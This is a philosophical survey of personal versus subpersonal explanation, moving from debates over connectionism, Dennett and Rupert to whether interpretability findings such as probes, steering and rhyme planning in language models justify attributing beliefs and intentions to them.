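Suppose the woman at the bus stop hears that the number 11 has been cancelled, and infers that it won't come. The next day she hears the same about the number 24, and infers that the 24 won't come. She makes both inferences because she understands what "cancelled" means. Davies thinks that if a single capacity is at work in both, then a single inner state must explain both. The same mechanism has to take her from the premise to the conclusion each time, and it isn't enough for the two processes to share some part along the way. Davies calls a process of this kind *causally systematic*.

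Networks with distributed storage often seem to lack such a state. Paul Smolensky, a leading defender of these networks, admitted that the pattern for coffee in a cup has only a family resemblance to the pattern for coffee in a jar. Davies therefore concludes that if our brains are networks of this kind, we don't meet a condition for being thinkers.

Block's machine helps to show why this is attractive. Its table has separate, unconnected entries for the cancelled 11 and the cancelled 24, and that is a good reason to deny that it understands the word. But there are many possible mechanisms between a table and a single repeated state. Network A gave the right answer for "Cats have legs" because its weights encoded overlapping information about cats and dogs. Similarly, what Smolensky's patterns for coffee have in common might explain why people draw similar conclusions about coffee in cups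 and in jars. Egan accepts that a thinker's inferences come from mastery of a concept, but denies that common sense requires this mastery to be one computational state. That seems right, because Davies's argument supports the need for *some* common explanation, but not for an identical state each time.

Davies also saw that his argument leads to a puzzle:

1. I am a thinker.
2. If I am a thinker, a common inner state explains the inferences I draw with each concept.
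3. So a common inner state explains the inferences I draw with each concept.

I seem to know the first line just by reflecting, and if the second is true, philosophers can establish it by argument. But then I could discover how my brain is organised by thinking alone, when this ought to take experiments.

In later work Davies suggested that good grounds for the premises of an argument don't always give us good grounds for its conclusion. In an example from Fred Dretske, a visitor to a zoo sees striped animals in an enclosure marked "Zebras" and takes them to be zebras. If they are zebras, they aren't mules painted with stripes. But what she sees is no evidence that they aren't painted mules, which would look the same. Davies thinks that, similarly, my confidence that I think gives me no evidence about how my brain is organised. This explains why I have to learn that from experiments rather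 than reflection. It doesn't settle what I should believe if experiments show that my brain lacks the common states. I would then have to give up the first line or the second.

The argument would cause much less trouble if its second premise were weaker. If thinkers can't work by looking up their responses in a stored table, I can conclude without examining my brain that I don't work that way, and nobody is likely to object. Cognitive psychologists already have overwhelming evidence against such a table. The puzzle becomes serious only when philosophers claim that belief requires a kind of organisation our brains might lack.

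### Patterns and dispositions

Drayson reports that Fodor held that to have a belief is to stand in a computational relation to an inner representation. His view is a form of *representationalism*, on which a belief is an inner state with the right content and causal role. Representationalists have reason to look for beliefs among the parts of a network, but Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, thinks this is the wrong place to look.

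Dennett asks when a pattern is really there and not just imagined by the observer. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black squares. He then scatters errors over it. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 binary digits. You could instead send the rule for the squares and a list of the dots that break it. Ten binary digits are enough to pick out any one dot, so if nine are wrong, the list takes 90 digits and the whole message is much shorter than 900. As the errors multiply, the saving shrinks and finally disappears. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, even if nobody ever finds that description.

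Dennett thinks beliefs belong to a pattern of this sort in people's behaviour, which we use whenever we predict what they will do from the intentional stance. Some of these predictions fail, just as some dots break the rule for the squares. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity isn't one of its parts, but engineers have to take it into account to build things that stay upright. On this view, discovering that the brain stores information as Network A does would not show that people lack beliefs, because the pattern in their behaviour would still be there.

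However, the behaviour of Block's machine contains the same pattern, so Dennett needs his extra condition about explosive search to exclude it. The condition is less arbitrary than Block suggests. Someone who predicts the machine by its supposed beliefs can use the pattern to describe its replies briefly, but the machine doesn't use the pattern and stores every conversation in full. We could reasonably require a believer's inner workings to use the pattern, and very different brains could meet this requirement.

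Treating beliefs as mere patterns also fits badly with Dennett's 1969 claim that a fact about information processing makes one reason a person's real reason. If Clouseau's behaviour fits both of his grounds equally well, the pattern doesn't determine which one he used. Egan objects more broadly that when we say someone stopped smoking because she believed it was harming her health, "because" seems to mean what it does when we say a fire started because the wiring was overloaded.

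Since the early 2000s, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has developed a dispositional account of belief. On this account, a person believes something if she fits closely enough a stereotype of how people with that belief tend to act, reason and feel. Someone who believes that her keys are in the refrigerator will tend to say so if asked, to go there when she needs them, and to feel surprised if they are missing. The account differs from behaviourism because it includes tendencies to feel. If Block's machine has no experiences, it lacks part of the stereotype even if it talks well.

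Ramsey and colleagues mention that a person can have long believed that the keys are in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom. A representationalist can say that the belief is stored but the searcher hasn't retrieved it. Schwitzgebel would say that the searcher fits the stereotype in some ways and not others, and that there may be no further fact about whether he *really* believes it. Schwitzgebel's description is sensible for many muddled cases, but it gives up part of the commonsense view of Clouseau, since a broad tendency to act and think as if the train has stopped running isn't obviously something he could use on one occasion and not on another. Schwitzgebel could answer that Clouseau's conscious reasoning sometimes settles which ground he used, and that when nothing settles it, it is too much to expect an answer.

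### What would show that a creature has no beliefs

Suppose surgeons open up a man who has taken the number 11 to work for years and find that operators elsewhere have been moving his limbs and speaking through his mouth. Most philosophers in this debate could agree that his behaviour came from the operators' beliefs, not his. Egan thinks almost nothing we might learn about the brain would refute common sense, but she makes an exception for this case and compares it to a killing by someone under a hypnotist's control. Davidson said much the same about finding a radio in his artificial man.

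If the surgeons found a table of responses instead, Block and Peacocke would deny that the man had a mind. Davies would have to agree, because no single thing in a table explains a group of related inferences. Egan could agree too, since beliefs must be inner states that affect one another in certain ways, and a table may contain no such states. Dennett would agree only because of his condition on search, and Schwitzgebel only if the man felt nothing.

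The real disagreement is about a brain that works like Network A. For Ramsey and colleagues, and for Davies, finding one would show that the man had no beliefs in the ordinary sense. It would not show this for Egan, Dennett or Schwitzgebel. Dennett and Schwitzgebel would be more impressed by failures in what he does, for example if he said that the 11 went to Westminster whenever anyone asked but never acted on it or drew any conclusion from it. (Philosophers now debate which of these criteria to apply to language models.)

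The hardest case would be a discovery that human beings run on stored tables. Block says that if "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing people do, he would then have to admit that his machine was intelligent. He compares this to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would then exist and still be an atheist. Ramsey and colleagues likewise expect some readers to be so sure that people have beliefs that they will take the argument as evidence against distributed networks.

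But that would mean deciding how the brain works without studying it, as in Davies's puzzle. It would be more reasonable to conclude that we had been wrong about what beliefs require. Astronomers still believed in planets after rejecting nearly everything Ptolemy had said about them, and we could still believe that people have beliefs after rejecting the idea that each belief has its own place in the brain. We would have less reason to do so if the new science also meant that we couldn't predict what people do from what they believe, or truly say that anyone had acted on one belief and not another.

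## Explanations that mix the levels, and proposals to redraw the line

If people have beliefs, however their brains store them, an explanation of what someone did could cite both a belief and a brain process. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2000 that good explanations of action sometimes have to cite both.

His argument uses a distinction between two directions of explanation. We can explain why a window broke by saying that a child threw a stone at it. This is a *horizontal explanation*, which explains an event by what led up to it. We can also explain why glass shatters while steel only dents by describing how the molecules in glass are bonded. This is a *vertical explanation*, which explains a feature or capacity of a thing by its parts. Drayson notes that the names come from the habit of drawing time from left to right and large things above small ones.

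McDowell and Hornsby accept vertical explanation, which answers what McDowell calls the enabling question. They object to putting a fact about the woman's visual cortex into the horizontal explanation of why she boarded the bus. Bermúdez claimed that horizontal explanations of at least three central personal-level phenomena are inadequate unless they include subpersonal facts. Of these, skilled action has drawn a detailed reply from an autonomist.

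### The perfect backhand

Mondaca's *Las habilidades prácticas a la luz de la distinción personal-subpersonal* describes a disagreement between Hornsby and Bermúdez. Hornsby's example is a person turning on a light. We explain this by her intention to turn it on and her recognising the switch as the switch, and Hornsby holds that nothing about her brain would improve the explanation. Bermúdez thinks the example works only because it is so simple. If you lose a tennis match to a perfect backhand, you could say that your opponent is more skilful, has trained harder and was more determined to win, but all of this could have been true if he had missed. To explain why he extended his racket exactly that far, at that angle and at that moment, we need details of how his visual system guided his arm. Bermúdez calls an explanation that includes such details a *mixed* horizontal explanation.

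Mondaca replies that Bermúdez ties the skill too closely to particular movements. A good player can hit an expert backhand with many different patterns of muscle movement, and his coach never taught him which muscles to use. Someone who made the same movements outside a game would not have hit a winning shot. Mondaca thinks the backhand is a skilled action because the player hit it intentionally, as part of a practice he has mastered. We explain it by saying that he wanted to put the ball where his opponent would struggle to reach it.

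These points show that a winning backhand can't be identified with any pattern of muscle movement, but Bermúdez's argument doesn't need it to be. Windows can break in many ways, and we still explain why this one broke by citing a particular stone. Suppose your opponent had tried the same shot ten minutes earlier, with the same aim and training, and hit the net. His reasons were the same both times, so they can't explain why he succeeded only once. Perhaps his visual system estimated the ball's speed more accurately the second time.

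An autonomist could answer that reasons explain what people try to do, and that whether they succeed depends on many other things, such as wind. This is fair, but it narrows the claim that reasons explanations are self-sufficient. The player intentionally hit the ball into the corner, and didn't just try to. And unlike the wind, the accuracy of his vision is part of the skill we admire him for. So even if reasons can completely explain why he aimed for the corner, they can't completely explain why the ball landed there.

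### The interface problem

If both kinds of explanation are legitimate, we need to know how they fit together. Bermúdez named this the *interface problem* in a 2005 textbook. Jurjako (2025), in *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?*, quotes several of the questions Bermúdez used to introduce it. For example, how does an explanation that cites people's beliefs and desires fit with one that describes activity across populations of neurons?

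Bermúdez distinguished several responses to the interface problem. Autonomists think everyday explanation needs no support from brain science, so they don't consider the problem serious. Functionalists look for inner states that play the roles of beliefs and desires. Others, such as Patricia Churchland, expect everyday psychology and neuroscience to change each other as they develop.

Jurjako proposes a different solution, which starts from the work of the vision scientist David Marr. Marr thought that to understand a visual system, we need to know what task it performs, what procedure it uses, and how the brain carries out that procedure. When the woman recognises a bus, the task is to get from a flat image on her retina to a labelled object in three dimensions. The procedure might find edges where the light changes suddenly, work out a shape from them, and compare it with shapes in memory.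 Cells in her retina and visual cortex carry this out. For the mind as a whole, everyday psychology could perhaps describe the tasks, and the sciences could describe the procedures and how the brain carries them out.

Bermúdez had argued that this approach probably works only for *modular* systems, which do one narrow job and use little of what a person knows. Deciding whether to take the bus is not like that, because almost anything the woman knows could matter. Jurjako answers that the mind as a whole does have a task, which is to minimise *free energy*, a mathematical quantity that measures, roughly, how badly sensory input fits what the organism expects. An organism can improve the fit by changing its expectations or by acting to make them come true, an idea known as *active inference*. If the woman in some sense expects to be in Westminster by nine, boarding the bus helps make that expectation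 come true. On this view, her desires and the activity of her neurons are both ways of keeping free energy low.

Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, agrees that active inference is a promising way to think about the interface problem, but denies that it fits Marr's scheme. Almost anything has a task if we describe the task generally enough, as when we say that the body's task is to keep its internal state stable. Marr's scheme requires tasks specific enough for a scientist to find a procedure that performs them, and "minimise free energy" is too general for that.

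This objection also seems to count against the part of Jurjako's proposal that Bermúdez accepts. Even if we learned that a desire and a heartbeat both help to minimise free energy, we would still not know which neural activity goes with the woman's desire to reach Westminster, or whether to change our account of her reasons if that activity turned out to be abnormal. We might answer these questions with more specific models, but then those models would be solving the interface problem, and the general principle would contribute little.

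### What Dennett's distinction separated

Drayson thinks that only some philosophers face the interface problem, because autonomists use a different distinction. On her account, personal explanations are horizontal and attribute psychological states to whole people, while subpersonal explanations are vertical and attribute them to people's parts. This distinction doesn't imply that the personal level is autonomous. She thinks philosophers influenced by Sellars added that idea later, when they mapped Dennett's distinction onto their own contrast between reasons and causes.

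She also warns against inferring that there are two kinds of state because there are two kinds of explanation. If Fodor is right, the woman's belief about the bus *is* a computational state, so a personal and a subpersonal explanation may refer to the same state. Many philosophers use "subpersonal" for states that carry information the person can't report or reason with, such as the stored rules of grammar that let her understand "It goes to Westminster". Drayson recommends calling these states *subdoxastic*, Stephen Stich's term.

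*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* replies that Dennett's 1969 book supports more than one reading. Dennett treated pain as autonomous, but a person's real reason as a matter of her information processing. He also proposed replacing the ordinary word "aware" with two new terms. A person is *aware₁* of something if its content reaches the part of her brain that controls speech, so that she could report it. She is *aware₂* of it if its content is guiding her behaviour, whether or not she could report it. A driver deep in conversation who steers round a bend may be aware₂ of it without being aware₁ of it. Dennett wrote that the new terms still apply to whole persons "but have subpersonal-criteria".

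The paper concludes that autonomists and functionalists share one distinction and disagree about how its two sides are related. This is a better account of the dispute than Drayson's. Hornsby and Colombo disagree about whether facts about the woman's brain can be part of an account of what she does, and agreeing on what to call each level would not settle that. But the text can't show that Dennett was right to treat the three cases differently. If brain science can give us criteria for awareness, it is not obvious why it could never give us criteria for pain. An autonomist could also say that aware₁ and aware₂ are useful new concepts that leave the old concept of awareness unchanged.

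### Drawing the line by subject, category or question

Dänzer agrees with Drayson that the distinction should not presuppose a theory of the mind, but he thinks she draws it in the wrong place. Paul might, for example, be able to pick out flying mammals because he knows what bats look like and knows that no other mammals fly. This explanation is clearly personal, but it cites things that are true of Paul at the same time as his ability, not events that led up to it. Some psychologists explain how one system in a listener's brain analyses speech and passes the result to another, which works out what the speaker meant. That explanation is horizontal, but it is subpersonal. Asking whether a statement is about a whole person or a part doesn't help either, because "Paul is in a certain neural state" has Paul as its subject and is still subpersonal.

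Dänzer proposes that a statement is personal if it is *transparently about* someone's mental events or intentional actions, and subpersonal if it is transparently about the person's parts or internal organisation. A statement is transparently about something if this is obvious to anyone who fully understands the statement and has the relevant concept. He adds "transparently" because some functionalists think that statements about belief really are about internal organisation. Even if they are right, this isn't obvious to everyone who understands such a statement.

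Both Hornsby and Fodor could accept this version of the distinction, which is its main advantage. It also allows for statements that are partly personal and partly subpersonal, such as "He hit the corner because his visual system judged the ball's speed well." But for the same reason, nobody can use Dänzer's distinction to show that a subpersonal fact is irrelevant to a question about a person. He intends it only as a neutral way to ask how the personal and the subpersonal are related.

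Mason Westfall draws the line using the categories of folk psychology. On this view, a state or process belongs to the personal level if it is of a kind that people already recognise when they explain each other in everyday life. Jurjako, citing Westfall, includes character traits, habits and skills as well as beliefs and desires. "She waited because she is patient" is then a personal-level explanation, although it doesn't give her reason for waiting. Westfall's view improves on those that limit the personal level to rational thought and action.

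However, everyday categories change. People now say they check their phones for a "dopamine hit". If this became a standard way for people to understand each other, Westfall's line would apparently have to move to include it, even though dopamine is a brain chemical. A line that depends on how people currently explain each other gives little support to the claim that no discovery could change our personal-level concepts.

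One can also draw the line by what someone wants to know. Wilkinson (2014), in *Levels and kinds of explanation*, argues that there are different kinds of explanation because people have different explanatory concerns, and that a personal explanation answers a certain kind of "why" question. Wilkinson's example is delusional misidentification, in which a patient may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife. Jurjako and Wilkinson (2025) proposed a pragmatist account of the personal and the subpersonal.

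Suppose the man with this delusion changes the locks. His sister asks why, and learns that he thinks a stranger has been living in the house. If she asks how he could believe that, a doctor might tell her that, because of brain damage, his wife's face no longer gives him the usual feeling of familiarity. This may help her see things from his side, in which case a fact about his brain would have helped answer a question about him as a person. A neurologist planning surgery might use the same fact to answer a different question.

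Classifying explanations by the questions they answer handles such cases better than classifying them by what they mention. It also explains why Bermúdez and Mondaca seem to talk past each other, since one asks why the shot succeeded and the other asks why the player chose it. But it gives autonomists less than they want, because if a personal explanation is whatever answers the sister's kind of question, we can't rule out in advance that the answer will mention the brain.

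### Rupert: no separate personal level

Robert Rupert thinks philosophers should stop trying to draw a line between the personal and subpersonal levels. In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, he criticises the common practice of dismissing scientific findings that seem to bear on a question about the mind, on the grounds that the findings are subpersonal and the question is personal. He calls this *isolationism* and compares it with practice in other sciences, where a molecular biologist can't dismiss a result in biochemistry by saying that she works at a different level. She has to show that this particular result makes no difference to her question.

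Rupert argues that science does not support isolationism, because scientists have not found that a separate personal level explains what people do. Their most successful models, he says, draw on whatever helps to account for the data. One of his examples is the work of Tom Griffiths and colleagues, who use Bayesian models of thought. They first work out how an ideal reasoner would respond to the evidence, then use the result to guide their search for the processes behind people's less than ideal performance.

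Suppose a bus is approaching in heavy rain, and the woman has to say whether it is an 11 or a 17. She knows that six in ten buses on this road are 11s and the rest 17s. The blurred number she sees is three times as likely to look that way if the bus is an 11 as if it is a 17. Using Bayes's rule, she can multiply the odds of 6 to 4 by 3 to get 18 to 4, or a probability of about 82 per cent that it is an 11. An ideal reasoner who wanted to be right would therefore always say "11". But people who get the same evidence repeatedly don't always give the same answer. To fit their behaviour, a modeller might add a *noise term* that makes the woman say "17" one time in ten.

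Her knowledge of the buses on this road is the sort of thing we mention when we give someone's reasons. The noise term is not a belief or a desire, and she can't find it by reflecting on her thoughts. But the model can't predict her answers without both, and it doesn't assign them to different levels. Rupert says the best models found in this way contain all kinds of subpersonal elements, including noise terms, parameter settings and imperfect search strategies.

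Rupert concludes from this that beliefs, desires and conscious states may well exist and may help to cause what we do, but that no boundary separates them from the many other states that also help. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, he concludes that we won't find the self at a personal level either. If he is right, the interface problem, as Bermúdez stated it, would disappear. We would still need to find out how the woman's knowledge of buses interacts with noise in her visual system, but this would be an ordinary scientific question about how several causes combine.

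Rupert also argues against philosophers who say that brain science makes personal-level facts intelligible. Suppose neuroscientists find brain activity whose structure closely matches the steps of an inference. This might help us understand how people can draw inferences. But the closer the match, Rupert says, the less reason we have to think there is also a separate, personal-level inference for the activity to explain. And if we can understand the personal level only by connecting it closely to the brain, claims about it become open to revision when the brain science changes.

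The first part of this argument works only against people who think the inference and the neural activity are two different things. Davidson thought they were one event with two descriptions. We can likewise describe a game of chess as a series of moves or as pieces of wood changing place on a board, and nobody concludes that there were two games or that there were no moves. The second part is stronger because it doesn't depend on how many events there are. An autonomist who wants to use brain science to understand how people reason must accept that its findings might also show that she is wrong about their reasoning.

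Defenders of the personal level can also question what Rupert's example shows. The modeller can call part of the process "noise" only because she has an idea of what the woman *ought* to have answered, given her evidence. Rupert would reply that thinking about ideal reasoners is just an efficient way to find good models, which scientists then judge by how well they fit the data. That plausibly describes what cognitive scientists do, but the rest of us want to know more than what predicts the woman's answer. If she says "17", we may want to know whether she made a mistake or had seen something we missed, and to find out we have to compare her answer with the evidence she had.

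Rupert anticipates that some philosophers will want to accept any distinction that has some physical basis. He objects that this standard would also admit the distinction between witches and other people. Villagers may have reliably picked out supposed witches by their warts and ragged clothes, but no one had the power to curse. The comparison is a good objection to the standard, but it is unfair to explanation by reasons. Supposed witches could not do what people said they could, whereas someone who wants to go to Westminster and thinks the number 11 bus goes there usually does get on it. Rupert can accept this, because he allows that the person's belief and desire may be real causes and objects instead to giving them a level of their own.

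Peter Carruthers (2025) uses cognitive science to challenge the common-sense picture of how beliefs, desires and intentions lead people to act. His target is the usual account of what belongs at the personal level, whereas Rupert's is the boundary around that level. A philosopher could therefore accept either challenge and reject the other.

A defender of the personal level can accept mixed models and still keep much of her view. Such models don't threaten irreducibility, because they use terms for what a person believes without translating them into terms for neurons. Many everyday explanations, including Hornsby's example of the light switch, can still be complete. Hornsby can also still say that we see how thoughts lead to actions only when we consider the person, but she can't say that we must leave everything else out.

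The defender can no longer dismiss a finding merely because it is subpersonal. She needs to show, for each question, that the finding makes no difference to the answer. She can do this when the question is why the tennis player aimed for the corner, because he would have had the same reason however well his visual system judged the ball, but not when the question is why he hit the corner this time and missed it ten minutes before.

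## Attributing beliefs and intentions to language models from their internals

When someone asks a chatbot which bus goes to Westminster and it answers "Take the number 11", she may explain the answer as she would explain a stranger's, by saying that the chatbot thinks the 11 goes there and wants to help. The chatbot runs on a *language model*, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The chatbot's software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further to give the kind of answer people rate highly.

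The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of *layers*. The numbers it computes for a particular text are its *activations*, and they change with every text, whereas the weights of the connections normally stay the same after training. Researchers can record any activation, change it, and run the same text again, which nobody can do with a person's brain.

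A *feature* is a pattern in a model's activations that stands for something. Researchers also use the word for the thing the pattern stands for, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) try to clear up this confusion in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. In 2024, researchers found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. Changing activations to change behaviour is called *steering*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether a sentence the model has just read is true.

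### What would play the part of the person?

A reasons explanation is about a whole person, and it is unclear what would take the person's place when we explain what a language model does. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists four candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers has considered: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" of it that may run across several machines, and a *thread*, which is roughly the series of instances that serve one conversation.

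Neither the model nor the hardware is a good candidate for the thing that has the beliefs and intentions. A single model takes part in a vast number of conversations at once, and may recommend the bus in one and argue against it in another. A company may use different machines to answer successive messages from the same user. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which leaves open whether it has a mind.

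Another candidate is the character the model presents, such as a patient tutor or a pirate. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss whether such characters have beliefs, desires and intentions. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that they don't, because several models may help produce one character in one conversation, so there is no single lasting thing with a mind that could be the character. This argument is weak if the processing is merely spread over several places, since a woman whose brain controlled her body by radio would still have beliefs. It is stronger if different models take turns, because then little except the transcript may continue from one reply to the next.

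Whether we attribute a belief to the network or to the character it plays affects what counts as evidence. Suppose a user asks a model to play someone who thinks the Earth is flat. The character says that the Earth is flat, while a probe might indicate that the network still registers "The Earth is round" as true. These findings don't conflict if the first is about the character and the second is about the network. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein roughly follow this division in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They look for representations of the world mainly in the language model, and for dispositions to act mainly in the chatbot.

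### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to identify whole propositions and an AI system's attitudes to them. Researchers can find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge without learning what, if anything, the system thinks about the bridge. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. And if it represents that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, it could believe this or aim to bring it about.

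Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a *thought log*, a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An extended version would also link each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. With such a log, we could tell whether the donor at the charity dinner gave to help the children or to be admired. Nobody can yet make a reliable log, even for a language model.

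To write an entry in the log, researchers need to know what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Most theories appeal to *information*, meaning what in the world the state correlates with, or to *use*, meaning what the state makes the system do. The bridge feature meets a simple version of both criteria, since it responds to the bridge and makes Claude talk about it.

Chalmers also avoids the dispute about minds by allowing *generalised* attitudes. Even a thermostat can have these, because it represents the present temperature and has the goal of reaching another. This makes his programme easier to carry out, but its success less relevant to the dispute about autonomy. Hornsby accepts that her word processor behaves *as if* it had beliefs, so to disagree with her, one must claim that some machine really has them.

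Goldstein and Levinstein consider that stronger claim and think half of the case for it is good. Their main example is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. Using probes, researchers could predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they changed the activations to represent a black piece as white, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. It also played equally well in games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, though its training included no games with that opening. This is good evidence that it doesn't work like Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a stored table.

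Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have the dispositions to act that belief and desire require. Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as editors and file systems, now break a large task into parts, test their work and change their plans when something fails. But their goals come from the user, most start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does. The first point is weak, because an employee's goals at work also come from someone else. The instability is more serious. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and the next wants to write a poem. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and may say different things to different people without changing what it believes. The second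 suggestion would be hard to check without examining the model's internals.

### Four conditions on a belief, and the search for truth inside a model

Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein favour looking inside language models for beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they point out that the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on a model. An economist can find out how confident a person is by offering her bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions, and argue that the more fully an internal state meets them, the more useful it is to think of that state as a belief.

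| Condition | What it requires | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The states are mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs | They mark "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | They fit together logically, and rewording a sentence makes no difference | They mark "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
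| Uniformity | Researchers can read them in the same way whatever the subject | A probe works for cities and fails for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on them, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Researchers reverse them and the model behaves as before |

Beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help to explain its success, and mostly true beliefs would do that. So it makes sense to require accuracy, even though people have plenty of false beliefs. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where true statements also tend to have other properties, such as being accepted by most experts. A probe could detect one of these properties instead of truth. Requiring coherence as well doesn't remove the problem, because what experts accept is also fairly coherent.

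Uniformity is a different kind of requirement, which Herrmann and Levinstein call pragmatic because its purpose is to make the states useful to the people studying them. A model might track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another. Its internal states would then be hard to interpret, but that alone is a poor reason to deny that it has beliefs.

A simple test with negated sentences showed that the early probes weren't detecting truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but their statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

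Later work did better. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark showed that true and false statements separate clearly in the activations of large enough models, and that researchers can make a model treat a true statement as false by changing those activations. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two relevant directions in models' activations, one that tracks truth in general and another that is sensitive to whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

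A simplified example shows how this could cause a probe to fail. Suppose the general direction reads +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The other direction gives the same readings for affirmative statements but reverses them for negated ones. The two directions give identical readings on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those may add them. The sum is 2 for "Paris is in France" and −2 for "Paris is in Spain". But it is 0 for both "Paris is not in Spain" (1 − 1) and "Paris is not in France" (−1 + 1), so the probe can't separate the true statement from the false one. A probe that reads only the general direction gets all four right.

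In 2025 Yuntai Bao and colleagues tested whether truth directions carry over to more logically complex statements and to question answering. Friedman and Duede cite this work as evidence that researchers can overcome many of the earlier problems, although they see no consensus yet about whether models have beliefs. So there is now fairly good evidence of accuracy, and some probes now work on negated statements. Some of these results also support uniformity, at least across the subjects tested so far.

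There is less evidence on use. Researchers often ask a model whether a statement is true, reverse the activations, and see whether its answer changes. If it does, the model uses the state to answer that question. But a person who believes that umbrellas keep people dry also takes one when it rains. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing for this kind of use by pushing the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, then asking the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on something like the belief about umbrellas. Nobody has yet tested use in this way across a wide range of tasks.

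*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that probes can find what a user wants to achieve with a message, even when the model responds only to the literal words. Steering can make the model act on this information, so it was available but not used by default. A model could similarly represent whether a statement is true without using that information by default. One failure to use it would not show that the model lacked a belief, since people also fail to act on what they know. But if a state hardly ever affected what the model did, there would be little reason to call it a belief.

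### Does a model store propositions separately?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that the discovery of a hidden code that kept a network's stored facts functionally separate would threaten their argument against beliefs. Researchers have found something like this in language models, but only in part.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how the model GPT-J completes the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in". As Chalmers explains, they first disturbed the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations in one layer after another to see which brought the answer back. The last layer mattered most, as one would expect, but certain activations in a middle layer also mattered a great deal. Researchers could adjust the model there to make it answer "Rome" instead, and it then also advised people to fly to Rome to see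 the tower.

If beliefs were separate, we would expect the edit to change one belief and its consequences. But when researchers gave the altered model "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "The Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could easily complete the phrase. Related work also found that models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. The researchers seem to have changed something closer to a link between phrases than a belief about a tower.

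There is better evidence of separation in how a model represents text it has just read. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France, the activations carry information about both people and both countries at once, so the model has to keep track of who lives where. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that when a model connects a name with a country, the activations for the two share values in what they called a "binding subspace". Feng and colleagues used this to build probes that can list the propositions in a simple text, such as that Greg lives in Italy.

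This supports Egan's reply to Ramsey and colleagues that states can have separate effects without having separate locations, but only for information that is currently active. It is much less clear how separately the weights store the thousands of facts that a model learned in training.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Suppose the woman at the bus stop intends to retire at 65. Her intention doesn't describe how things are, as a belief would. It guides what she does. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, discusses five marks of intention in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, and her plan has all of them:

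- It has a *directive function*, because its job is to make the world fit it.
- It is *distal*, because it can concern something far in the future.
- It is *abstract*, because she can retire in many different ways.
- It involves *commitment*. She has settled the matter and won't reopen it without a reason.
- It is part of *planning*. It leads her to save money and rules out plans that conflict with it.

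The best-known candidate for an intention in a language model comes from a study of rhyme. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended with the words "grab it". They used *circuit tracing*, in which they replaced parts of the model with components that behave in nearly the same way but have far fewer active features at a time, so that they could trace how one feature affects another. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second, and Claude then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When they suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme.

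The early state therefore affected both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. It is less clear how many models do this. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered a range of models at the end of the first line and could change both the rhyme and the words before it, even in models with only a billion weights. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found information about the coming rhyme in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it when writing.

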